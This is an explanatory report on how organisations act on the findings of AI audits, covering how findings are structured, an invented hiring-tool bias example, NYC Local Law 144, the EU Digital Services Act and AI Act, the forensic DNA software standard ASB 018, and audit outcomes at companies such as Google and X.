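# Acting on the findings of AI audits: technical difficulties and working practices

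## What is an AI audit, and what does acting on its findings involve?

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated expectation. Auditors have examined systems such as hiring software, welfare-fraud detection, exam monitoring, video recommendations and chatbots. They have checked whether these systems treat groups of people alike, whether they work, and whether they follow the law. When an auditor concludes that a system falls short, somebody has to work out why, change something, and check that the change helped. This is a separate job from auditing, usually done by different people, and even a good audit can leave them with little idea where to start.

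### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Assessors count as independent if they are operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, even if they work for the same company. The target must be specific, so a study of a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. An open-source component can stand in for a closed product, as in one audit of the exam-monitoring service Proctorio, which examined OpenCV, the open-source software Proctorio uses. Accountability means that the result should inform a judgement with consequences, so a paper on fairness in the abstract is not an audit if it doesn't even imply such a purpose.

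The expectations can be loose. Birhane and colleagues accept anything from a list of AI principles to a numerical threshold. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes audits a little more narrowly, as evaluations that typically test compliance with standards set beforehand. Loose expectations can make findings harder to act on. An organisation that has breached a numerical threshold can tell when it is compliant again, but one that has fallen short of "fairness" may first have to argue about what would count as enough.

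### Who audits, and what they can see

In-house auditors are employees of the organisation they audit. Contracted auditors work for a firm that the organisation hires. Outside auditors, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators, have no contract with it.

The literature has no settled names for these groups. For example, when a platform pays an accounting firm to audit it, Birhane and colleagues call the firm an "internal" auditor because it has a contract with the platform. Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for an organisation's own audit team, so the same firm would be external. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call it a second-party auditor, between the first party (in-house) and the third (outside). The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires "independent auditors" for the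 largest of them, but Birhane and colleagues class these auditors as internal.

The auditor's position affects what can happen after an audit. In-house auditors can talk directly to the engineers, but their results rarely reach anyone outside the company, as Verma and colleagues note. Contracted auditors keep some distance from the company but may cater to it because it pays them. Outside auditors can publish what they like, but they struggle to get the information they need. Birhane and colleagues add that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods once the results are out.

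How much access an auditor has is a separate matter from who employs them, although the two tend to go together. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect the code, the data and the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some organisations grant less than either and share only their documentation. Hartmann and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for outside auditors to do their work properly. Black-box access is often enough to establish that a system treats two groups differently, but much less often enough to explain why.

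### The parts of a finding

A finding is an auditor's statement that a system or organisation departs from a stated criterion. AI auditing is new and has few settled conventions for writing findings, but government auditors have one worth borrowing.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes standards for government auditors in a manual known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), covers performance audits (roughly, audits of how well a public programme works) that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The Yellow Book's rules on findings, in GAO's *Requirements*, list four elements, and the 2024 text, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, keeps them:

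- The criterion is the required or desired state, which may come from a law, a contract, a standard or a benchmark.
- The condition is the situation that the auditor actually found and documented.
- The cause is whatever made the condition depart from the criterion, and there may be more than one.
- The effect is the consequence of that difference, actual or potential.

A recommendation is the auditor's statement of what to do about a finding. GAO treats it as separate from the four elements of a finding but bases it on them. The performance audit handbook of IDI (2025), an organisation that supports public audit offices around the world, covers the recommendation and the four elements in a single chapter. According to GAO's *Report Content*, a recommendation should follow logically from the findings, aim to resolve the cause, and state clearly what action to take. It works best when the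 auditor addresses it to people with the authority to act and when the action is specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable.

Auditors need to develop only the elements of a finding that the audit's objectives call for. If the objective is to establish the current state of a programme, GAO regards a finding that reports only the condition as complete. An auditor asked to calculate selection rates can therefore properly stop after reporting them. But recommendations are supposed to address the cause, which nobody has looked for in such an audit.

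### A hiring tool, from finding to closure

An invented case shows how this plays out. A company has 250 applicants for a type of job, and a software tool scores their applications and selects some of them for interview. Of 200 applicants from group A the tool selects 100. Of 50 applicants from group B it selects 19. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, so the rates are 50% and 38%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often:

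0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US regulator for discrimination at work, has a rule of thumb for such ratios in guidelines that date from 1978. Federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). The hiring tool is slightly below that line. If it had selected one more applicant from group B, 20 out of 50, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, so how far to trust the figure is a statistical question. Under the guidelines, a gap wider than the rule permits may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a narrower gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

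The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. It has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared and that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that such an agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law. Auditors can keep using 0.8 as a benchmark either way, but if the guidelines are rescinded, they will have to be more careful about saying whose benchmark it is.

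The ratio gives the auditor two of the four elements, the criterion (the four-fifths rule) and the condition (0.76). It gives at most part of the effect. At group A's rate, 25 applicants from group B would have gone through, six more than did, but that only restates the condition in different units. The full effect depends on whether those six could have done the job, what they lost by missing the interview, and what legal risk the company now runs.

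The finding does not include the cause of the disparity. The tool may have learned from past hiring decisions that disfavoured group B, it may misread CVs in a format that group B uses more often, or the company's advertisements may have drawn a differently qualified pool from each group. Any of these could produce the same 0.76, but they call for different remedies. For example, retraining the model would not change who responds to the advertisements.

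Birhane and colleagues divide an AI audit into four stages: discovering possible harms, identifying standards, analysing performance and communicating the results. The company's work of acting on the findings begins roughly where these stages end. Only some of the audit studies they surveyed led to the accountability their authors wanted.

An auditor who doesn't know what causes a disparity can justify recommending little more than "find out where the disparity comes from and reduce it". That is measurable but not very specific. The EEOC guidelines offer a starting point. When a selection process as a whole has an adverse impact, the employer should evaluate each component, and when two procedures are about equally valid for the purpose, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

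The company then responds to the findings. GAO requires government auditors to include a summary of the views of responsible officials in their reports, and a private auditor might do the same. The company may agree with the findings, or it may dispute them on several grounds recognized in the guidelines. It could argue that the numbers are too small, or that a special recruiting drive made group B's applicants unusual that year. It may also have validated the tool, which means gathering evidence that the scores relate to job performance. This is the most fundamental reply, because under the guidelines a properly validated procedure can have an adverse impact without counting as discriminatory. The company could also point out that the tool is only one step in its hiring. If the process as a whole shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will usually not pursue a single component.

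Suppose the company accepts the finding. Its engineers, or those of the vendor that sold it the tool, then have to diagnose the problem by finding its root cause, which is the part of the data, training objective, model or surrounding system that produces it. In this example, they discover that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B.

An auditor trained on the Yellow Book would probably look for a further cause. In GAO's own example, an organisation failed to comply with a law because it had designed one of its internal controls badly, and the cause is the control. The equivalent here would be that nobody at the company compared selection rates before putting the tool to use. Both this and the penalty for gaps explain the disparity, but they lead to different repairs. If the engineers only remove the penalty, a later version of the tool could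 bring the disparity back by some other route, and again nobody would notice. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* notes that identifying root causes may improve auditors' recommendations. In the hiring case, the engineers identified the cause after the auditor had written the recommendation.

Remediation, or the fix for short, is everything an organisation does to remove or reduce the problem a finding describes. The company's engineers then retrain the model without the employment-gap variable, and the company starts comparing selection rates before each new release.

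Verification is the check, after remediation, that the problem has gone or shrunk. Somebody, preferably not a person who built the fix, repeats the original measurement on new applicants and also tests whether the tool still picks out people who can do the job. With only 50 applicants from group B in a round, the company may need several rounds to get a reliable ratio, and the EEOC guidelines allow for evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small. GAO requires government auditors planning certain new engagements to ask which earlier recommendations management has carried out, and to evaluate whether management took appropriate corrective action on those that could matter to the new work.

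A finding is closed when the auditor, or whoever oversees the process, records that the matter is settled. Management can settle it by fixing the problem or, as GAO's guidance allows, by making a reasoned decision to leave things as they are. GAO lists it as a separate deficiency when management has heard about a problem but has neither corrected it nor concluded that it needs no correction.

This process can fail at any of these steps. The auditor may have measured badly and reported a problem that doesn't exist. The recommendation may go to people who have no authority over the system. The organisation may dispute the finding or never respond to it. Engineers may be unable to find the root cause, particularly when a vendor owns the model. A change may close the measured gap but damage something that used to work. The people who made the fix may be the only ones to check it, using the same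 data they tuned it on. The organisation may mark the finding as closed when it has only announced a fix.

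## What do laws and policy papers require after an audit finds a problem?

If the company with the hiring tool operated in New York City, it could publish its impact ratio of 0.76 and keep using the tool. EU law requires more. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to respond in writing to their auditors' recommendations, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to correct a system that breaks the Act's rules or take it out of use. All of these laws leave the engineering largely to the company, which works well only if the company knows how to fix the problem.

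### New York City: publish the result

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. Employers may not use such a tool unless they have made sure it has been audited for bias and have given the required notices, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post it publicly, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers who break these rules face civil penalties.

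The law penalizes employers for failing to audit, publish or notify, but it sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require them to change anything after a bad result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant might cite a published ratio of 0.76 in a lawsuit. That risk may lead an employer to repair the tool, or not to publish.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers early in the law's life and found published audit reports from 18. Each of the other 373 may have broken the law or may have had no software that falls under it. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with lower ratios decided that the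 law did not apply to them.

The required audits also compare outcomes only by race and gender, so a tool that rejected most older applicants could still have excellent audit results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. The department struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local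 blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting. The department also has more money and staff than before, and *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement of the laws the department oversees. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 should lead to more audits and more notices to candidates, but it would not require anyone to fix a tool.

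### The Digital Services Act: answer the auditor

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found that threshold adequate. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets out the audit rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives more detailed ones. The company pays for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties, which range from writing intelligible terms and conditions to assessing the risks that its service creates for society.

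The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion on whether the company met its legal duties. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that met 29 duties out of 30 would get the same overall opinion as one that met none, so the opinion is a poor guide to how much needs fixing. But the rule does stop a company from hiding one serious failure behind many easy passes.

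For each duty where the conclusion is not simply positive, the auditor's recommendations must be specific to that duty and include a recommended timeframe. If the auditor proposes measures to achieve compliance, it must explain how they would affect the "materiality threshold", the level of deviation beyond which the audit's conclusions would reasonably change. Suppose an auditor tolerates late answers to 5% of user complaints and finds that 12% are late. If it recommends hiring more staff, it should explain whether that is likely to bring the figure below 5%. This is manageable for complaints. For a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, the auditor would have to predict how a design change would alter a risk to society, which is a hard engineering problem.

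Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must then give reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance. This is a form of "comply or explain" that applies only to the recommendations, and the company must still meet its underlying legal duty.

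A month is enough time to plan changes to a complaints form, but very little time to find out why a recommender system favours a certain kind of video. The company doesn't have to finish the work in that month, and its measures could include an investigation, but Article 37 does not require the company to identify a cause.

The company also cannot hire its auditor to help fix the problem. The auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The Delegated Regulation lists developing or maintaining systems and designing internal controls as examples of such services. The ban protects the auditor's independence, but it also means that people who have spent months examining the system cannot be paid to help repair it, so most of what they have learned has to reach the engineers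 through the report.

The next year's audit checks the repair. It covers the period that begins where the last audit ended, and it includes the company's compliance with Article 37 in the previous round. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the company took due account of the earlier recommendations. If the same firm carries out both audits, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective.

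When the company has taken measures against risks to society, the auditor must also compare how it addressed those risks before and after the measures. This could amount to proper verification if the auditor measures the risk itself, but the wording allows the auditor to compare only the company's procedures. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel finds a similar ambiguity in the rules on risk assessment. Most of the detailed provisions cover how the company assessed its risks, and few cover whether the assessment was correct.

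It is also unclear how far a company may shape the criteria for its own audit. The Delegated Regulation tells auditors to define the criteria on the basis of information from the company, including the company's own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible metrics, because otherwise the auditor would be testing the company against the company's own interpretation of the law. In the first audits, however, some auditors left interpretation to the company. Facebook, for example, defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. A company that sets its own benchmark also partly decides how much it has to change after a bad result.

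Regulators use the audit as one source of evidence among several, and a negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union (2022), national regulators can order a company to end an infringement and impose remedies. If other powers have failed and the infringement continues and causes serious harm, they can require the company's management to adopt an action plan and report on it. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission supervises the duties that apply only to the largest services. If it finds that a company has breached one of these duties, the company's action plan must include independent audits of whether the company has carried out the plan's other measures.

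### The EU AI Act: correct the system or withdraw it

Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to act immediately when it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act. That reason could come from an audit, but also from a customer's complaint or the provider's own tests. The provider must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

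Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after they reach the market, by collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. A provider that does this well should be able to see whether a repair has lasted.

A provider that can't find a repair can still comply with Article 20 by taking the system off the market. But withdrawal can be very expensive, which gives the provider a strong motive to decide that the system conforms after all. There is plenty of room for that decision when the problem is bias, because the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, even for hiring software, which counts as high-risk. A ratio of 0.76 would not by itself prove that a hiring tool breaks the rules.

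The start date for these duties is less settled than their content. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Anyone relying on Article 20 will need to check which date applies to the system.

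### A standard that was meant to limit use

If nobody can repair a system that fails under certain conditions, its users can stop using it under those conditions. American crime laboratories are supposed to do this with probabilistic genotyping software, which compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the explanation that the suspect contributed to the sample than the explanation that somebody else did. The software's reliability depends on the sample, particularly on how many people's DNA it contains.

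A laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases. The 2020 standard ASB 018 is meant to ensure that these tests show where the software can be trusted. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's tests had established.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated these tests as audits and examined five reports on STRmix, a leading program of this kind. All five audits complied with the standard when it was read as permissively as its wording allowed. But none of them used the failures it found to restrict the kinds of sample the laboratory would use the software on.

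The reports avoided that step in various ways. A report from New York described false positives, results that wrongly link a person to a sample, as "not a failure of STRmix". A later New York report found several false negatives but said that a trained analyst would notice something odd and rerun the software correctly. The laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this, and there was reason to doubt it, because users in the same audit had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Colorado's report simply advised analysts to be careful. Some laboratories did decide to report weak likelihood ratios as inconclusive, but this doesn't help when the software gives a strong ratio that is wrong.

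Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the wording of the standard. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but the standard sets no minimum test for either. It refers to the "limitations" of a system without defining them or requiring a laboratory to list the ones it finds. It also defines validation in terms of predetermined specifications but doesn't require anyone to write them down. A laboratory that has never stated what error rate it would accept can call almost any rate expected. Maryland's report concluded that the software had performed "as expected" with false negative rates of up to 16%.

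Five reports are too few to establish how laboratories usually behave, especially since all concern the same product and three predate the standard. An accreditation body might also read the standard more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. But they mainly asked what the wording permits, and a few examples are enough to answer that.

### What policy papers assume about repair

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit schemes, in areas as different as organic food, children's products and nursing homes, to see what AI policy could learn from them. In 12 of the 13, the auditor can recommend or make changes, and in four the results have to be public. But the paper's discussion of what should happen after an AI audit is mainly about who gets to see the results. It proposes a register of audit reports, repeated audits, and the use of audit results to write general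 standards. It does not discuss what a company should do about a problem it doesn't know how to repair.

One of their examples is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies and agrees not to publish certain deficiencies if the firm remedies them within 12 months. This is a sensible incentive when the firm knows how to fix the problem, for instance by training its staff or checking their work more carefully. When nobody can trace the cause of an AI model's fault, the same incentive could reward a company for making the measured gap disappear before the deadline, whether or not it had fixed the cause.

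Repeated audits can show that an attempted repair has failed, even if nobody knows in advance what the right repair is. Raji and colleagues point to recurring audits which revealed that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

Raji and colleagues also want auditors to ask narrower questions. They argue that vague mandates produce results that are hard to turn into enforcement or changed practice. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing, rather than whether the platform is biased. This would help a company understand what it had done wrong, but wouldn't necessarily help its engineers find out why the system had done it.

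When a problem has no known remedy, the AI Act provides for withdrawal, and ASB 018 is meant to limit use. The Delegated Regulation's legal distinction between obligations of means and obligations of results may also help. A company meets an obligation of results only by achieving the result, such as publishing a report on time. It meets an obligation of means by making the right sort of effort. The DSA's duty to mitigate risks to society looks closer to an obligation of means, because it requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures but does not require the risk to disappear. A platform could therefore comply while part of the problem remained, which is realistic but makes it harder to decide when the platform has done enough.

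### Should rules prescribe the method?

There are good reasons to let the company choose how to repair its system. An auditor who doesn't know the cause, as in the hiring case, may order the wrong repair. Law also changes more slowly than software. The Commission's full evaluation of the DSA, for example, is not due until November 2027, five years after the Act came into force. And an auditor who prescribes a repair has an interest in finding, a year later, that it worked.

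Overly detailed rules may also encourage box-ticking and discourage auditors from developing their own skills, according to research on accounting standards cited by Raji and colleagues. But they also cite a study of Belgium, where a move towards more rule-based audit procedures reduced errors and made auditors more independent. This research is about how people audit, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies should repair AI systems.

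When a standard leaves the method open, the result it requires can become vague too. Jin and colleagues argue that flexible wording suits those who must follow a standard partly because it lets them continue as before. Of the five genotyping reports, three were written before ASB 018 existed and a fourth did not mention it, yet all four could count as compliant. A standard that existing practice already meets will not improve that practice, and may make the practice look more respectable in court.

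Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard should require the organisation to state what performance it would accept, specifically enough that a test could show the system falls short. In their view, the standard does not have to set the metric or threshold itself, but it should specify who is responsible for what, the least they must do, and any intermediate steps on which later requirements depend.

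The proposal covers how audits are conducted, but it could be extended to how companies fix the problems found. A rule could require a company to record the suspected cause of a problem, name the person responsible for the repair, and state in advance what measurement would count as success. Engineers would still choose the repair. The rule would have to accept "cause unknown" as an answer, because a company pressed to name a cause might otherwise pick a convenient one. In that case, the rule could require the company to explain how it will look for the cause and limit the harm in the meantime.

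## How often do audited organisations act on the findings?

Nobody has measured how often audited organisations act on findings overall. In the best-documented cases, organisations agreed to most of what their auditors recommended and reported many changes within a year. They published much less evidence that the changes worked. An organisation accepts a recommendation when it agrees to act on it, and implements it when it makes the change. The change is effective only if it removes or reduces the original problem.

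### A survey of audits and their consequences

The broadest evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022. They also looked at audits in six other domains: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and corporate audit reports. They counted as impact any change to the audited system, the organisation or its wider environment that followed directly from an audit. This definition was generous, since even press coverage of a neglected harm could count. They relied on the audit reports and related news stories for evidence.

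Birhane and colleagues concluded that only some of the studies they surveyed led to accountability, but they gave no percentage, and their method could not have produced a reliable one. Academics usually publish before the audited company has had time to respond, so their papers rarely record what happened next. Outside academia, the survey covered prominent organisations, such as the news outlets ProPublica and The Markup, which probably get better results than most. Birhane and colleagues found the most impact in journalism, but that may partly reflect which journalists they looked at.

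According to the survey, academic auditors seldom attach concrete demands for change to their findings. The word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, compared with a third of the abstracts of "ecosystem" audits, which examine the institutions and communities around a system. Counting words is a crude method, but the result is consistent with the survey's broader observation.

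Auditors had more success when they named a target and said what they wanted it to do. By contrast, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA and set the audit's scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but a campaign group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so the audit may have had little to do with the decision.

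### Repairing a model or dropping it

The best-known early evidence that companies can repair a model after an audit comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three products' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

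The re-test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not. Their products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies named in the original audit to improve, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The re-test does show that the three companies' repairs worked on the measure used, which most audit records do not show.

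Other organisations respond by abandoning the system. Nari Johnson and colleagues studied 40 such cases for *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). They define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. They describe a campaign as typically moving through discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", often returning to earlier phases. Because they chose cases that ended in abandonment, their study cannot show how often audits lead to it.

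Birhane and colleagues give several examples. After legal campaigns by the non-profit Foxglove, the exam regulator Ofqual dropped an algorithm it had used to set A-level grades, and the Home Office stopped using one to sort visa applications. Researchers withdrew the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images after an audit of its contents.

Abandoning a system is attractive when nobody knows how to repair it, because nobody has to diagnose the fault first. But people still need exam grades and visas, and whatever replaces the algorithm may have the same fault. Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't change models that developers have already trained on it.

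### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. All of them had agreed to take part. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors made 296 recommendations. The organisations accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%, and set out actions in response to each one.

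This measures only what companies promised to do. Companies that volunteer for a regulator's audit are probably more willing to change than their competitors. Even a reluctant company has good reason to agree, since the regulator can fine it and agreeing takes little effort until the work starts.

After the initial audits, ICO followed up with "certain organisations" where significant risks or areas of non-compliance remained. It reviewed their evidence and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. This is better evidence than a company's own account, but "towards" could describe work that had barely started or was nearly finished. ICO does not report how many recommendations the organisations completed, or whether completing them solved the problem.

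The organisations also rated the audits out of 10. They gave 9.7 for improving their understanding of privacy risks in their tools, 9.3 for improving their understanding of the law, 9.3 for raising awareness among senior leaders, and 9.0 for helping to reduce the risks. They may have been polite because a regulator was asking, but the scores for understanding are plausible because an auditor can correct some misunderstandings by explaining them. For example, several providers had wrongly classed themselves as "processors", which only handle data on a recruiter's instructions, when they were legally "controllers", with much wider duties.

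Other problems needed more than an explanation. Some providers checked their tools for bias using guesses about candidates' gender or ethnicity, often based on their names. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for the purpose. A provider that accepts this has to persuade candidates to supply the information themselves and then check the tool again, which may reveal a bias that the guesses had hidden. Another company could not show how it kept the training data for its search tool separate from the test data, so its tests might have missed serious errors.

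The 97% figure includes all of these along with recommendations to rewrite contracts and privacy notices, so readers cannot tell from it whether the companies changed their models or only finished the paperwork.

### Google's second audit

The DSA requires very large platforms to respond to their auditors in writing, so their records are more detailed. The accounting firm EY audited five Google services for the year to 31 May 2025. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) reports 352 audited obligations across the five. EY concluded that Google complied with 331 of them, or 94%, and reached a negative conclusion on 21.

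Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of the 21. EY assessed 11 of those fixes during the audit, nine of which dealt with problems from the previous year's audit. The evidence for the other seven fixes is Google's own account. The table shows the ten negative findings that still had a recommendation when EY finished.

| Problem | Services | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| One policy had no concise summary | Shopping | Promised a summary |
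| Some policies were not available in all 24 official EU languages | Maps, YouTube | Promised to publish or assess the missing versions; YouTube had completed one policy |
| Two of 30 replies to people reporting illegal content did not explain how to challenge the decision | Maps, Play, Shopping | Refreshed guidelines and improved quality checks |
| One of four notices from trusted flaggers was handled late | Maps, Play, Shopping | Fixed a system that had given the notice the wrong priority; promised a wider review |
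| Three of ten notices from trusted flaggers were handled late | YouTube | Updated guidance and escalation procedures |

Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations known as trusted flaggers. For Maps, Play and Shopping, Google traced the late notice to a technical fault and fixed it within about two months of the end of the audit period. YouTube had changed its procedures in March 2025, during the audit period, but EY did not test the new version. Google's total of 18 seems to include this untested fix. The European Commission asks companies to explain on its form how each measure achieves compliance, but Google wrote "N/A" for all of its trusted-flagger fixes. The changes may well have worked, but outsiders would need another audit to find out.

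Google objected to the rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion on a service negative. It argued that a negative conclusion can result from poor documentation or an isolated event, and that auditors must record one even when the company has already fixed the problem. The details support this, as a single late notice apparently produced a negative conclusion for each of three services.

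However, Google's preferred figure of 94% can also mislead, because it gives a missing policy summary the same weight as a failure to reduce risks to society. A negative label may also make a company more likely to act. Google had fully dealt with 18 of the 21 negatives, but with only six of the comments EY attached to another 26 obligations that it judged Google to have met. Most of the unfinished ones concerned risk assessment and mitigation, where Google had carried out part of EY's advice.

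### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor under the DSA, FTI Consulting, was much more critical of its client. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responds to 37 items, and X declined to carry out the recommendations in 12 of them. In five of the 12, including those on assessing and mitigating risks to society, X said it would wait for the Commission's decision, because the Commission was already investigating the matter and might interpret the law differently from FTI.

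FTI had found that X judged its safeguards only by how much prohibited content its own systems missed and users reported, so X could not confirm that the safeguards were reducing risk. FTI recommended that X set an objective for each safeguard and test whether the safeguard met it. Whatever the Commission decided, X would have benefited from knowing whether its safeguards worked. Waiting for the decision might have made sense if FTI had instead proposed an expensive redesign.

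X disputed the other seven on their merits. It refused to email advertisers about restrictions because advertisers already see notices in the tool they use to manage their ads, which seems reasonable. It also rejected stronger age checks, arguing that few of its users are minors, that official guidelines were still to come, and that the DSA does not allow regulators to require extra personal data for this purpose. In the form's space for alternative measures, X entered "not applicable" in 11 of the 12 cases, and in the other it offered to adapt if circumstances or guidance changed.

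The auditor, FTI, was unsure what to recommend on one finding. When X confirmed that a post was illegal in one EU country, it did not check whether the post was illegal in others. FTI suggested that staff escalate such posts but warned that this could conflict with X's other duties under the Act. It thought the best course was for the Commission and the platforms to discuss the problem urgently. X replied that it was available to talk.

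X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. X (2025) reports that BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including all five on which X had put off acting. BDO reached no negative conclusions on the rest and made no recommendations, so X had nothing to implement. FTI had rated X's age checks negative, and X did not explain in its reply to the second audit whether it had changed them or BDO had judged them differently.

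X had also accepted some of FTI's recommendations, such as new procedures for suspending users who repeatedly post illegal content. In the second audit, BDO examined only the design of these procedures, because it saw no occasion during the ten-month audit period when X had to apply them. The audit therefore produced no evidence about whether they worked.

### Should auditors judge a company under investigation?

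BDO argued that the Commission's proceedings were a sign that X might not be complying. Without the documents behind them, it could not identify all the relevant risks or design adequate tests, so it withheld its opinion, which auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first year, auditors withheld opinions on the duties to assess and mitigate risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

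The auditors have a point, since an opinion given without important evidence could be wrong, and a company might use a favourable opinion to defend itself. But an auditor can examine the company's own systems without seeing the Commission's file, and can state what it has not seen. FTI reached conclusions on X while the investigation was open. Albert objects that disclaimers remove scrutiny where it is most needed, possibly for years if the company appeals. Holznagel doubts that the disclaimers have a sound legal basis.

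Investigations can take years. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary view on scam advertisements in December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). An auditor that waited for the outcome would have reported nothing about Meta's handling of these risks for more than two and a half years.

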